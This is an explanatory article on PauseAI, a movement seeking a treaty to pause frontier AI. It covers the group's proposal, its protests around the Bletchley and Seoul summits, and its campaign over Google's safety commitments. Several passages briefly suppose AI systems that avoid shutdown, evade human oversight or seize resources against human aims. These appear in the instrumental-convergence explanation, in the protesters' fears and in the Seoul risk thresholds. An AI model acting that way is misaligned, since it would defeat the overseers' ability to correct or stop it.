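# PauseAI's protests at the Bletchley AI Safety Summit and its international protest days

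## What PauseAI is and why it aimed at summits

PauseAI is a volunteer movement that wants governments to agree on an international treaty halting the development of the most powerful AI systems. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded it in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. Over the following year its members demonstrated outside AI companies and ministries, at Bletchley Park during the first intergovernmental summit on AI, and in many countries at once before the second summit. They fear that AI companies will build a superintelligence before anyone knows how to control one, and that humanity could die out as a result. A superintelligence is a system that outperforms humans at nearly every intellectual task.

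### The spring of 2023

The demand for a pause is slightly older than the group. It became widely known through the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and it wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange one quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols. The letter's web page shows 31,810 signatures. Nine days later, the institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) clarified that it was not asking for an end to all AI research or to the use of systems already on the market.

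The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a much shorter text on 30 May, a single sentence declaring that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The sentence proposed no policy and did not mention a pause, but people building the technology had now publicly acknowledged the danger, and PauseAI quoted the statement in press releases for the rest of the year.

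Meindertsma, then 31, started PauseAI between the letter and the statement. He had first worried about AI after reading *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and became more worried after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told Meaker (2023), for the WIRED profile *SAFETY FIRST*, that he cried every other day and that each goodbye to his parents or friends felt as if it could be the last. He put his job on hold. PauseAI's *About Us* dates the founding to May 2023, while *rag tag group* (Politico Europe, 2023) puts the launch about a month before 24 May. The group's first public action was a protest at Microsoft's Brussels office on 23 May.

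The group has since spread to more than fifteen countries, with thousands of supporters and volunteers, on about $600,000 over three years. These figures come from *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a 2026 appeal for funds by da Rui and Maxime Fournes. Fournes is now PauseAI's chief executive, and Meindertsma chairs the board. PauseAI US, led by Holly Elmore, is a separate organisation with its own approach.

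### The AI summit series

In its press release for the Brussels protest, PauseAI (2023) asked governments, and the European Union in particular, to organise a summit on the risks of AI. The British government announced one on 7 June, fifteen days after the Brussels protest. In *Why we need AI Safety Summits*, a web page from late 2024, PauseAI describes persuading one government to host a summit as its original primary goal, and puts the announcement five weeks after its first protest.

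The United Kingdom hosted the first summit in the series, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. France, with India as co-chair, held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, and India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reports that the next summit will be in Geneva in June 2027, and La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) gives the dates as 21 and 22 June. The Bletchley summit was by invitation only. The roughly 100 people invited included ministers, AI executives and scientists, and 28 countries attended. Heads of government took part in the Seoul summit, along with representatives of the United Nations and the OECD.

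### The proposal and its changing wording

PauseAI's proposal, in its version of 9 October 2024, calls for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until their makers know how to build them safely and keep them under democratic control (PauseAI, 2024). A treaty, which all UN member states would have to sign, would establish the pause and set up an international AI safety agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Developers would need the agency's approval to start a training run above a certain size. PauseAI gives one billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, as an example. Developers would also need approval to deploy a model, after experts had tested it and tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. The agency would hold regular meetings on the progress of safety research.

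For the largest general systems, approval depends on a much harder condition: a guarantee of safety. The condition applies to any model that meets one of three criteria:

- more than 10^12 parameters, a thousand times the size in the approval example
- more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) in training
- capabilities that its makers can expect to exceed GPT-4's

To catch violators, PauseAI suggests tracking specialised chips, monitoring energy use, inspecting data centres and chip factories, and rewarding whistleblowers. The proposal does not cover narrow systems, such as image recognition for diagnosing cancer. The halt has no end date. PauseAI accepts that nobody may ever solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI system pursue what its makers intend. In that case, PauseAI would never permit the training of the systems the halt covers.

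The wording of PauseAI's demand has changed several times. In May 2023 the group wanted a pause "until we are sufficiently prepared". That summer Barten and Meindertsma defined the pause as a government ban on training any model likely to exceed GPT-4, with a limit based on the amount of computation and adjusted as algorithms improved. For the Bletchley protest PauseAI (2023) demanded an "immediate and indefinite pause" on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. By February 2025 PauseAI (2025) was calling for a "temporary pause" on the most powerful general systems. This change is smaller than it sounds, since the 2025 text still sets no end date and makes the end of the pause depend on safety and democratic control.

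The 2025 text also replaced its reference to GPT-4 with a score of 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, which is roughly what GPT-4 had scored. It dropped the requirement that every UN member sign. PauseAI now wrote that the summits had produced nothing legally binding, and asked for a new treaty process that would be fast, include both the United States and China, and have buy-in from all countries without giving any single one a veto. The April 2026 wording (PauseAI, 2026) would give a large enough coalition of countries a veto over the deployment of even a safe superhuman system, including over the values its developers instil in it.

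### Six steps from a race to a protest

PauseAI laid out its case for summits piecemeal, in press releases and web pages. The Brussels press release already runs from companies to countries to a summit; later pages fill in the rest. In order, the argument goes like this:

1. No company or country will pause alone. The company with the best model can charge the most for it, and the leading country gains economic and strategic power, so each has a reason not to stop first. People inside the laboratories tend to understand the risks, according to PauseAI's *Theory of Change*, but they have strong incentives to put capability before safety. Politicians who understood the risks might still not want to slow their own country's industry. In July 2023, with the open letter more than three months old, PauseAI (2023) observed that not one AI company had obliged.

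2. So the pause must be international. If one country stops, the others carry on, and the first human-level AI may then come from what PauseAI's *mitigating pause failures* terms a "non-cooperative actor". PauseAI does not conclude that national governments should wait. In June 2023 PauseAI (2023) urged the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, to pause development at home before the summit, on the ground that a national pause would set a precedent and make a global one likelier. But it does not expect a country to hold out for long while its rivals continue.

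3. An international pause takes a treaty. International agreements, for PauseAI, mean treaties, and it wants this one to bind. In July 2023 the group looked briefly to the UN Security Council, which was about to hold its first meeting on AI, as one of very few bodies where such a treaty could take shape.

4. Governments start and sign treaties at summits. A small group of countries often begins, and others join later, but the negotiators have to meet in person. PauseAI's *Towards the next AI Safety Summit (Seoul 2024)* has the flattest version: "The only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." Barten and Meindertsma had already thought the autumn 2023 meeting a fitting moment to sign.

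5. A few ministers decide there. With 28 countries in the room at Bletchley, the number of people a campaign had to persuade was small. PauseAI addressed them directly, asking the guests at Bletchley to put safety before economic growth. Before Seoul it pressed ministers, some of whom had not planned to go, to attend and open treaty negotiations.

6. Even small protests win press coverage, recruits and pressure on those ministers. The subject is new, so a handful of people with placards can get very good coverage, as an earlier version of PauseAI's *Theory of Change* has it. Coverage makes the public aware, awareness brings support, and support eventually makes politicians feel responsible. A protest also brings in new members and gives the existing ones a sense of community.

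PauseAI thinks the public and politicians lack urgency about AI risk, and it refers to *Don't Look Up*, the 2021 film in which the authorities shrug off an approaching comet. It thinks it already has enough support from experts and the public, citing figures that 86% of AI researchers regard the problem of controlling AI as real and important and putting public support at 64% to 69% of Americans. Because it believes politicians need to feel the danger as well as be informed about it, the group encourages its members to show fear and anger openly, use simple language and defer to the experts who are already worried. Alongside the protests, volunteers email and meet politicians, stay in touch with them, and ask them to put AI risk on the agenda and draft a treaty.

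By 2026 PauseAI's emphasis had moved from summits to the voters ministers answer to. Da Rui and Fournes describe legislators who accept the argument but do nothing because no constituents are asking them to act. One member of the European Parliament, Saskia Bricmont, agreed with the group at a conference in Brussels but wanted more public support. In this later account, protests signal how large and serious the constituency is. PauseAI still asked supporters to sign a petition and write to policymakers around the New Delhi summit. It also called a demonstration outside the European Parliament for 23 February 2026 to ask the EU to begin treaty negotiations itself.

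### Precedents, chips and a syllabus for delegates

PauseAI cites three treaties in support of the third and fourth steps. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, countries phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, such as chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), and PauseAI credits it with the layer's gradual recovery. The Stockholm Convention of 2001 covers persistent organic pollutants, which are long-lived poisons, such as DDT and dioxins, that build up in living things. PauseAI emphasizes that governments banned or severely restricted several of these chemicals after scientists warned that they travelled long distances through air and water. The third treaty bans blinding laser weapons. PauseAI argues from the laser and CFC bans that countries can also ban superhuman AI by treaty, since they have banned dangerous things this way before.

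PauseAI's volunteers could also seek a pause without a summit, by lobbying the companies that make AI chips possible or the governments with leverage over them. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train large models, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI reasons that if any one of the three stopped, the whole AI industry would have to pause. This concentration also matters to the treaty, because inspectors can monitor a supply chain with so few companies.

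PauseAI wrote an agenda for the summits that consists mostly of teaching. The group reasoned that many delegates would know too little about AI safety to follow the discussion or make good decisions. It suggested that governments require delegates to study the subject before they came, and that the summit include a few more days of instruction, an idea the group itself called unconventional. The course would start with neural networks, large language models and the market forces behind them. It would then cover superintelligence and the alignment problem, including two ideas that underlie much of the worry. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system can be highly intelligent and have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the idea that very different goals give a system the same reasons to acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The next part would cover policy, including international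 governance, money for safety research, the risks of publishing AI research and the treatment of open-source models. The delegates would negotiate the treaty only after finishing the course.

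## The 2023 protests, from Google DeepMind to Bletchley Park

### London and Brussels in May

PauseAI's first British protest was outside Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, in Handyside Street near King's Cross station in London. The organisers announced two sessions, at midday on Friday 19 May 2023 and in the early evening of Monday 22 May. That weekend they planned to recruit outside a London conference of effective altruists, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI. The organisers wanted a worldwide moratorium on systems more powerful than GPT-4. They hoped for up to 30 people and thought the protest might become weekly. They promised to stay on the pavement, obey the law, and be informative and even funny.

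Foot (2023), in the local press report *Watch out! The robots are coming*, describes a smaller gathering of two campaigners with a banner and a table of academic papers and chocolate brownies. They were Alistair Stewart, a 27-year-old master's student, and Joseph Miller, a 23-year-old research engineer in AI. Both stressed that DeepMind was not their only target. Stewart thought AI was plausibly a bigger threat to human existence than climate change, because some people now expected human-level systems within years or even months. Miller worried about "take-off", when an AI starts to improve itself and each version builds a smarter one faster than people can follow. DeepMind did not comment to the newspaper, so Foot quoted the company's website about acting as "responsible pioneers".

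The dates are not in dispute, but whether the DeepMind protest was PauseAI's first depends on who counts as PauseAI. Westminster Extra's *Warning… ‘governments are racing ahead’ with AI* credits Stewart and Miller with the first one in the United Kingdom. A dated list on PauseAI's website put the DeepMind protest first, followed by one at OpenAI in San Francisco on 20 May and one at Microsoft in Brussels on 23 May. Yet PauseAI also calls the Brussels protest its first public action, and other accounts agree. Perhaps they count from the first protest by the founder's own circle and treat the London and San Francisco volunteers as allies who were using the same name.

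Politico Europe counted five protesters in Brussels. They stood outside the Microsoft Innovation Center over lunch. They had signed up through the chat service Discord, where PauseAI also asked them to read a code of conduct. PauseAI had picked Microsoft because the company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was racing Google and Anthropic to build the most powerful models. The group hoped that Microsoft would publicly support a pause, but its main demand was for a summit, which only governments could grant. PauseAI wrote the press release, in Dutch and English, for people who had never thought about the subject. In it, the group said that half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance that superhuman AI will end humanity, and asked readers whether they would board a plane if half its engineers gave it a 10% chance of crashing.

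### From company offices to Whitehall

Over the next few weeks PauseAI took its protests to governments. It lists a protest at the UN building in New York on 3 June, four days before Britain announced the summit, and one in Parliament Square in London on 8 June, the day after the announcement. Others followed in Melbourne, in London again and in the Netherlands. PauseAI gives dates and places for these smaller events but no attendance figures.

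On 29 June, PauseAI protested at the Office for AI, then the unit responsible for AI policy in the British government's science and technology department. It called its volunteers to Parliament Street in Westminster for two hours that afternoon. They wanted Rishi Sunak to pause AI development in Britain first, without waiting for the autumn summit, which they said "might be too late". They would have considered even a pause by Britain and the United States alone, lasting only until the summit, a large step. They also wanted Britain to draft concrete safety requirements for the summit to take up, arguing that no other country had so many AI safety experts in one place.

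PauseAI had identified a tension in the government's position. Sunak had just set up an AI Safety Taskforce with an initial £100 million and put it under Ian Hogarth, who in April had published a *Financial Times* article headed "We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI". But Sunak had also tweeted that the taskforce was meant to "dramatically speed up UK AI capability". The protesters said this acceleration was dangerous and sent the wrong message to the countries coming to the summit. No national pause followed, and PauseAI did not publish a turnout figure.

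In San Francisco, Holly Elmore, later the head of PauseAI US, organised a protest at Meta's offices on 29 September. She wanted Meta to stop releasing the weights (parameters) of its language models, which anyone could then download and run. PauseAI lists the event as "not officially PauseAI". By Elmore's count, 25 people came, along with more journalists than she could easily handle.

### The first international protest day

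On Saturday 21 October, PauseAI made its first attempt to have local groups protest in several countries at once, all about the coming summit. Announcements of the protest's size differ. The day before, Elmore (2023), in *TOMORROW*, listed seven locations in six countries: San Francisco, Boston, London, The Hague, Melbourne, Ottawa and Copenhagen. In its press release, PauseAI (2023) announced protests in eight countries, leaving out Boston and adding Jerusalem and Berlin. In September the Campaign for AI Safety (2023), an allied group, had also advertised Brussels and Italy, but not yet Melbourne, Ottawa or Copenhagen. The list of locations was evidently changing until late, and the press release may have been out of date. In a podcast interview a few months later, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, Elmore spoke of seven protests in total, so seven is the better-supported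 number.

PauseAI asked policymakers and summit guests to work towards a ban on creating superintelligence. It blamed lobbying for the lack of any such draft law, saying politicians were mostly meeting the heads of AI companies. The London protesters were to gather in Parliament Square Gardens at 2 p.m. In an interview for Foot (2023), *New Pause AI demand for moratorium*, Stewart spoke about lost jobs, disinformation and cheap mass surveillance before extinction. He was "slightly more optimistic about the politicians" than in the spring, because the British government seemed to take the matter seriously compared with others, but he still saw it as a protester's job to tell politicians they were not doing enough. In a government statement for the same article, the technology minister Paul Scully praised a new AI Standards Hub but did not mention a moratorium.

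PauseAI had expected the largest protest for an AI moratorium so far "by a wide margin". It is hard to tell whether it got one, because a count has surfaced for only one of the cities. Someone who went to the San Francisco protest commented under another copy of Elmore's post, *Tomorrow the largest AI safety protest ever*, estimating the crowd at 30 to 40. That is small for a city at the centre of the AI industry, though it is the highest figure on record for any of the group's 2023 protests. The commenter already knew about 80% of the participants from the Bay Area's rationalist, effective altruist and AI alignment circles, and did not think the pause campaign had yet sparked an independent movement. But perhaps a quarter of the groups passing by took a flier, some drivers honked in support, and an estimated 2,000 to 3,000 people noticed the protest in two hours.

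Elmore replied that the San Francisco protests were cheap, at about $2,000 each, not counting her own salary. The attendee countered that the real cost was above $10,000, because many of the people there could have spent the time on work worth $100 an hour or more. Others doubted that a Saturday afternoon should be valued at working rates, and one participant said they would have paid to be there.

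A reader who had downvoted the post made a sharper objection, that protest is a "symmetric weapon" which works as well for a bad cause as for a good one. The reader added that protest ties a movement to its slogans, which would be awkward if faster AI development turned out to be safer, and that anyone with a background in AI safety would do more good by thinking, reading and running experiments. Another reader replied that people who hear academic arguments about extinction but never see anyone angry will assume the experts do not expect it soon, because anyone who did would be out protesting. A sympathetic reader hesitated to pass the invitation on to more experienced activists, who would want to know why the demand was only a pause and why GPT-4 should be allowed to stay. The San Francisco protest could not settle much of this. Its crowd came mostly from one social circle, which fits the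 sceptics' picture of protest as camaraderie, but most movements would look like that in their first months.

The October protest drew less press interest than Elmore had hoped, even though her group wore matching orange shirts and tried different ways of presenting the pictures. The earlier protest at Meta had a building, a company and a complaint that a reporter could grasp at once, and some of the journalists who came already had grievances against Meta to write about. In October, a few dozen people stood in a California park in solidarity with people elsewhere, talking about a meeting in England. Elmore could only guess at why the press was less interested. "It might've just been too tenuous," she said. She chose OpenAI for her next protest.

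PauseAI counted on press coverage to turn small protests into pressure on ministers, so if Elmore's guess is right, a summit is a poor subject for a protest outside the host city.

### At the fence in Bletchley

Eleven days later PauseAI protested outside the summit, as close as the police allowed. *What happens in Bletchley, stays in…* (Rowley, 2023), written for the *Islington Tribune*, describes the scene on Wednesday 1 November. Rowley had come from London but could not get close enough to Bletchley Park to see the grass. It was raining. High metal fences and road blocks surrounded the grounds, and dozens of police patrolled the edges on foot, on bicycles and on horseback. One placard read "Don't race if you don't know how to steer".

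Kabir Kumar, one of the protesters, told Rowley that he wanted his eight-year-old sister to live to be an adult, but did not think the world was on track for that. He expected that an AI smarter than people would not share their aims and would take the resources they need, or make the planet unliveable as a side effect, for instance by causing a nuclear winter to cool its servers. He doubted that anything the summit agreed would be enough. A passing Bletchley resident complained that the town had no work besides nail bars and takeaways, and that now AI was going to take over. After the summit, Sunak warned that "it's important not to be alarmist".

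Neither Rowley nor PauseAI gives a headcount for the Bletchley protest, the group's best-known of 2023. No other count has turned up, and nothing suggests that the protest was large. PauseAI mentions coverage in *New Scientist*.

The volunteers brought three separate requests, which PauseAI had already published for the October protest day:

- Policymakers should forbid companies to build a superintelligence. The rules, including restrictions on hardware, should apply before training begins, because a capability is very hard to contain once it exists.
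- Companies should declare their support for a pause in principle. PauseAI accepted that many of their staff were frightened but locked in a race, and asked them to show that they would rather not build the technology if stopping were a real option.
- The summit's guests should "be the adult in the room" and put safety before growth.

The request to companies is the most interesting of the three because it required no sacrifice. A laboratory could support a pause in principle and still continue training its models. But if enough laboratories had supported one, ministers could no longer have assumed that the industry would oppose a treaty.

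PauseAI's press release was also a reply to Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit and one of its organisers. PauseAI quoted him as having said that "pausing AI development now would be premature" and that he did not expect "hard controls" from the meeting. The quotation reaches us through PauseAI, but it fits what Clifford wrote under his own name a week after the summit. Clifford, in *What does the future of AI look like?*, lists five objectives for the meeting:

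- a shared understanding of the risks
- a process for international collaboration
- better safety practice among frontier companies
- joint safety research
- a showcase for the benefits of safe AI

None of these involves stopping anything. Clifford assumed that companies would release much more powerful models, "with unknown capabilities", in the following year.

Clifford and the protesters agreed on some points. He named misuse and loss of control as the two biggest risks, and Kumar was protesting because of loss of control. Clifford also thought that companies building potentially dangerous systems should face closer scrutiny. They disagreed about how much time was left. PauseAI complained that the British government, in a safety paper published the week before, had assumed that many years remained and had relied on estimates from before ChatGPT. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the expected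 date of the first AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with human-level ability in all areas) had moved from 2047 to 2026 in eighteen months. Meindertsma was glad that Britain was leading on safety but missed "the level of urgency that it deserves". Calling a pause "premature" is reasonable if AGI is decades away, but strange if it is three years away, given how long treaties take. Because the forecast moved by two decades in eighteen months, it is weak evidence for any particular date, though it is also a poor basis for assuming that there is plenty of time.

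### The Declaration and the other campaigns

Britain published the Bletchley Declaration on the day of the protest, so the protesters are very unlikely to have influenced its wording. According to the news site Context, 28 countries and the European Union signed it. They encouraged developers of frontier AI to be transparent and accountable, and called for work on fairness, bias, privacy and explainability (being able to say why a system produced a given result). They also mentioned the dangers of manipulated content, cyberattacks and biotechnology, and acknowledged that AI might cause catastrophic harm. The Declaration is not binding and does not limit AI training.

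Few observers had expected more. A week earlier, Chatham House's *The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance* (2023) had predicted that the meeting would produce no new international regulatory framework but could be an important first step. Meyer (2023), in *The Bletchley Declaration is no game changer*, still thought it a solid start, and Ciaran Martin, in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, judged that the summit had moved the world forward on AI safety "for all the carping". Meindertsma similarly saw the Declaration as a small first step, and said the world needed "binding international treaties".

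Like PauseAI, other groups were asking for more. In London, the Campaign for AI Safety (2023) put up a few billboards calling for a pause on scaling, meaning the training of ever larger models. Control AI, another advocacy group, ran a bigger campaign for limits on scaling and a new international safety organisation. Its campaign included a YouGov poll in which 60% of the British public endorsed a global ban on AI smarter than humans. But a petition for a worldwide moratorium, led by the British campaigner Greg Colbourn, had collected only 48 signatures by then.

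The louder criticism came from people who thought extinction was already getting too much attention. More than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners signed an open letter to Sunak, among them the Trades Union Congress (the federation of British unions). FE News' *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity* (2023) reported that they objected to a closed-door event dominated by large technology companies and preoccupied with speculative risks, when AI was already affecting workers and communities "in the here and now". Morning Star's *AI summit is dominated by Big Tech and a ‘missed opportunity’* reported the complaint that the government had shut out unions and rights groups. But the guest list in PoliticsHome's *AI Experts Find Rishi Sunak And Elon Musk Interview "Depressing* has 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. Jack Stilgoe,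 a professor of science policy at University College London and otherwise a critic of the summit, conceded that the government had done some listening.

The Citizens, a journalism nonprofit, held a rival People's Summit for AI Safety. Its director, Clara Maguire, rejected the idea that technology companies should report to world leaders on their own voluntary promises. On the second day of the Bletchley summit, the group also targeted delegates with AI-generated advertisements. The Citizens' *Advocates Target AI Safety Summit w/ Digital Ads* (2023) announced that these would appear on websites delegates visited while in or near the building. The advertisements accused Sunak of letting the big platforms set the agenda and were meant to let delegates experience being a target of doctored images.

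The open letter got far more press coverage than the protest. *AI Summit Open Letter media appearances* (2023), a list compiled by the letter's organisers, has 27 entries for the week of the summit, including the *Financial Times*, the *Guardian*, Bloomberg and Sky News. PauseAI names one outlet on its page about the Bletchley protest, *New Scientist*, which is also on the organisers' list. Both tallies are the campaigns' own, and editors were always going to be more interested in a letter backed by the country's unions than in a protest with placards. Still, newspaper readers that week were more likely to see the argument that the summit focused too much on extinction than the argument that it focused too little on it.

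PauseAI and the signatories of the open letter both objected to technology companies' influence over AI policy. PauseAI had blamed the lack of legislation on politicians who mostly met AI executives, and in a Savanta poll for PoliticsHome, 55% of the British public thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. But the signatories wanted ministers to spend less time on the danger PauseAI had come to Bletchley to talk about.

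## The May 2024 protest day before the Seoul summit, and what followed

### One date, fourteen cities

PauseAI held another international protest day on Monday 13 May 2024, eight days before the AI Seoul Summit opened. The central group chose the date and wrote the demands, and local volunteers organised the rest. PauseAI urged its supporters, "Take ownership of a protest and organize it yourself!" and offered to help. The preparations were loose. In an early draft of its web page for the day, PauseAI directed people in San Francisco to its Discord server for details, promised a link for Berlin and mistakenly listed the 13th as a Saturday.

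The demands on that page are the same three that PauseAI made in October and at Bletchley. PauseAI complained that none of the AI safety legislation lawmakers were now drafting would prevent or even delay a superintelligence. DailyAI's *PauseAI protestors demand a halt to training of AI models* (2024) quotes the group's stated goal of convincing "the few powerful individuals (ministers)" going to Seoul that only they could fix the problem. PauseAI wanted the summit's main result to be an international AI safety agency.

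KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause* reported that far fewer participants were expected at the Seoul summit than at Bletchley, and that Brazil's government and the software company Mozilla had opted out. Meindertsma called for a treaty and said that "the 22 people inside that room in Seoul" were the only ones who could stop the race.

*Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (Gordon, TIME, 2024) reported protests in thirteen countries, including Brazil, Germany, Australia and Norway. DailyAI counted fourteen cities, which is consistent because two of them, New York and San Francisco, are in the United States. That is about twice as many places as in October, but the crowds were small. Reporters counted about 20 people in London and a dozen in San Francisco. If the other cities drew similar numbers, some 200 people protested worldwide.

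The London group stood outside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose Office for AI PauseAI had picketed the summer before. They chanted "stop the race, it's not safe" and hoped that policymakers would hear. Their reasons were more varied than PauseAI's demands. Gideon Futerman, an Oxford undergraduate, said in a speech that companies had shown they could not be trusted by treating their workers badly and stealing other people's work to train their models. Tara Steele, a freelance writer, told Gordon that demand for her work had fallen sharply since ChatGPT came out, but she came mainly because she feared what later systems might do. She thought the experts' warnings were not reaching the public. Anthony Bailey, whose placard compared the human race to Russian roulette, expected companies to build the systems that people could most easily lose control of, unless something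 dissuaded them, because those systems are also worth the most money.

In San Francisco, the protesters went to OpenAI's headquarters in the morning. Some signs addressed to the staff read, "Quit your job at OpenAI. Trust your conscience." Liron Shapira, a spokesperson for PauseAI, hoped that regulators in Seoul would set a precedent that companies have no right to release ever more advanced AI on their own authority. OpenAI did not respond to KQED. The same day, the company announced GPT-4o, a faster version of GPT-4 that could also handle sound and video.

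The coincidence probably helped the protesters get press coverage. KQED put the new model and the protest in one headline, and its full article about the dozen protesters included an explanation of what a pause would cover. The larger San Francisco protest in October had drawn little press interest, and Elmore had guessed that its link to the summit was too tenuous. The May protest fits that guess, since it was also about a distant summit but took place at a company's front door and coincided with a product launch.

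### Why the protests stayed lawful

Nobody in these protests tried to block a door. PauseAI asks protesters in its code of conduct to stay nonviolent, obey the law, and cooperate with the police unless an instruction conflicts with their rights or safety. The code does not mention sit-ins, but obeying the law would rule out most of them, since occupying a company's lobby is unlawful in most places. PauseAI says it asks for nonviolence for a practical reason, which is that it thinks violence is the quickest way to undermine the message.

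Another reason is that PauseAI wants citizens, politicians and the AI industry to talk to one another, according to its *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause*. The group's chief executive and many of its staff and volunteers are engineers who used to work in the industry. They believe that many people still working there feel trapped in a race, which makes those people possible allies.

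Some activists thought this too mild. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both previously involved in PauseAI, launched a separate group, Stop AI, in 2024. In Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Elmore attributes the split to the pair's push for illegal civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," she said. In February 2025, Stop AI members chained the doors of OpenAI's headquarters while already facing charges over protests in 2024, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Kirchner argued that nobody can prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. PauseAI's position is similar, since it would end its pause only for systems with a guarantee of safety.

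PauseAI keeps to the law, but this has not entirely stopped people from associating it with groups that don't. After an attack at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, Fortune profiled PauseAI and Stop AI together.

### What Seoul produced

The Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) records that the leaders of ten countries and the European Union agreed to the Seoul Declaration on 21 May, as a successor to the Bletchley Declaration. The next day, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to a longer statement. Neither of the summit's two main texts is a treaty, and the governments did not create the agency PauseAI had asked for.

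The ministers did commit to trying to develop shared risk thresholds, the points at which a model's capabilities become a severe risk, before the next summit in France. Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a law firm's commentary, gives two examples of what such a threshold might cover: a model that helps someone acquire chemical or biological weapons, and a model that can evade human oversight. The second is the danger PauseAI was protesting about. In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the governments also promised to support further editions of an international scientific report on AI safety, whose interim version had come out shortly before the summit.

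The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists 27 countries, compared with 28 at Bletchley. Measured by signatures, attendance had held up better than PauseAI feared. But China, which had signed the Bletchley Declaration, is not on the list. PauseAI's whole argument is that no country will stop unless its rivals do, so losing China mattered more to its campaign than losing several smaller countries would have.

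The companies' text went further than the governments'. On the opening day, the UK government announced that 16 AI companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary pledges. The signatories included American firms, Zhipu from China and an institute from the United Arab Emirates. They promised accountable internal governance and public transparency about their approach to safety. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough. According to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), more organisations had joined by February 2025.

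The promise not to develop a model is the closest any summit has come to a pause, but it falls far short of PauseAI's demand that developers stop until an international agency lets them continue. The commitments let developers continue until they themselves decide they should stop, and no government can punish a developer that decides wrongly.

### Google and the missing safety report

Google was one of the 16 signatories, and it provided the first serious test of the pledges for PauseAI. On 25 March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then arguably the most capable model from any company, free for anyone to use. It published no safety information with it. In PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, the group lists what happened next:

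- On 3 April Google's head of product for Gemini explained to the news site TechCrunch that there was no model card, a document describing how a company built and tested a model, because the release was "experimental".
- On 16 April Google published a model card, which did not mention outside testing.
- On 28 April it added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them.
- By June it had published further technical reports, still without saying who the testers were or whether any government was involved.

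PauseAI based its accusation on two of the commitments. In the first commitment, the companies promised to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". In the eighth, they promised to explain "how, if at all" outsiders such as governments take part in assessing risks. PauseAI argued that Google had violated the intent of the first and the explicit terms of the eighth.

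That distinction is fair. Google told Nolan and Kahn (*Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, 2025) that it had tested the model before release, and the first commitment gives no deadline for publishing the results. Google's conduct is harder to defend under the eighth. That commitment includes the words "if at all", so Google could have met it by saying that no government had tested the model. But when Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American safety institutes had evaluated it, Google did not answer. The commitments let a company withhold details that would increase risk or give away disproportionately sensitive commercial information, but the name of a government institute seems unlikely to be either. Google's best defence is that the eighth commitment has no deadline either, so a late explanation might still count.

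Nolan and Kahn also criticised OpenAI for publishing a report on its Deep Research system weeks after the launch, and noted complaints about how little Meta had disclosed about Llama 4. PauseAI had a local reason to single out Google, whose AI laboratory is headquartered in London, within reach of British protesters and members of Parliament.

On 30 June 2025 PauseAI held a mock trial of the company outside the laboratory's London offices, where PauseAI had held its first British protest. The group expected more than 100 people and afterwards called the trial its biggest protest yet. According to *One Year of PauseAI UK*, an account by the British branch's organiser, none of their earlier protests had reached 50 people. The branch had held a training conference that month for about 60 volunteers from around the world, which may have increased turnout. Louis Bergman, a protester quoted in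 *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, told Loubser that he had flown in from Philadelphia and wanted AI companies to face at least as much regulation as a meat packer or a hairdresser.

PauseAI still described a moratorium as its ultimate goal, but its formal demands were modest. It asked Google to define "deployment" as the moment the public can use a model, to publish a timetable for safety reports, and to name the outside testers of each model and the dates of their tests. PauseAI argued that if companies could ignore their promises while the risks were low, nobody could hold them to account when the risks were existential. It also wanted to protect the standing of the summits, which would suffer if a signatory could break a commitment without consequences.

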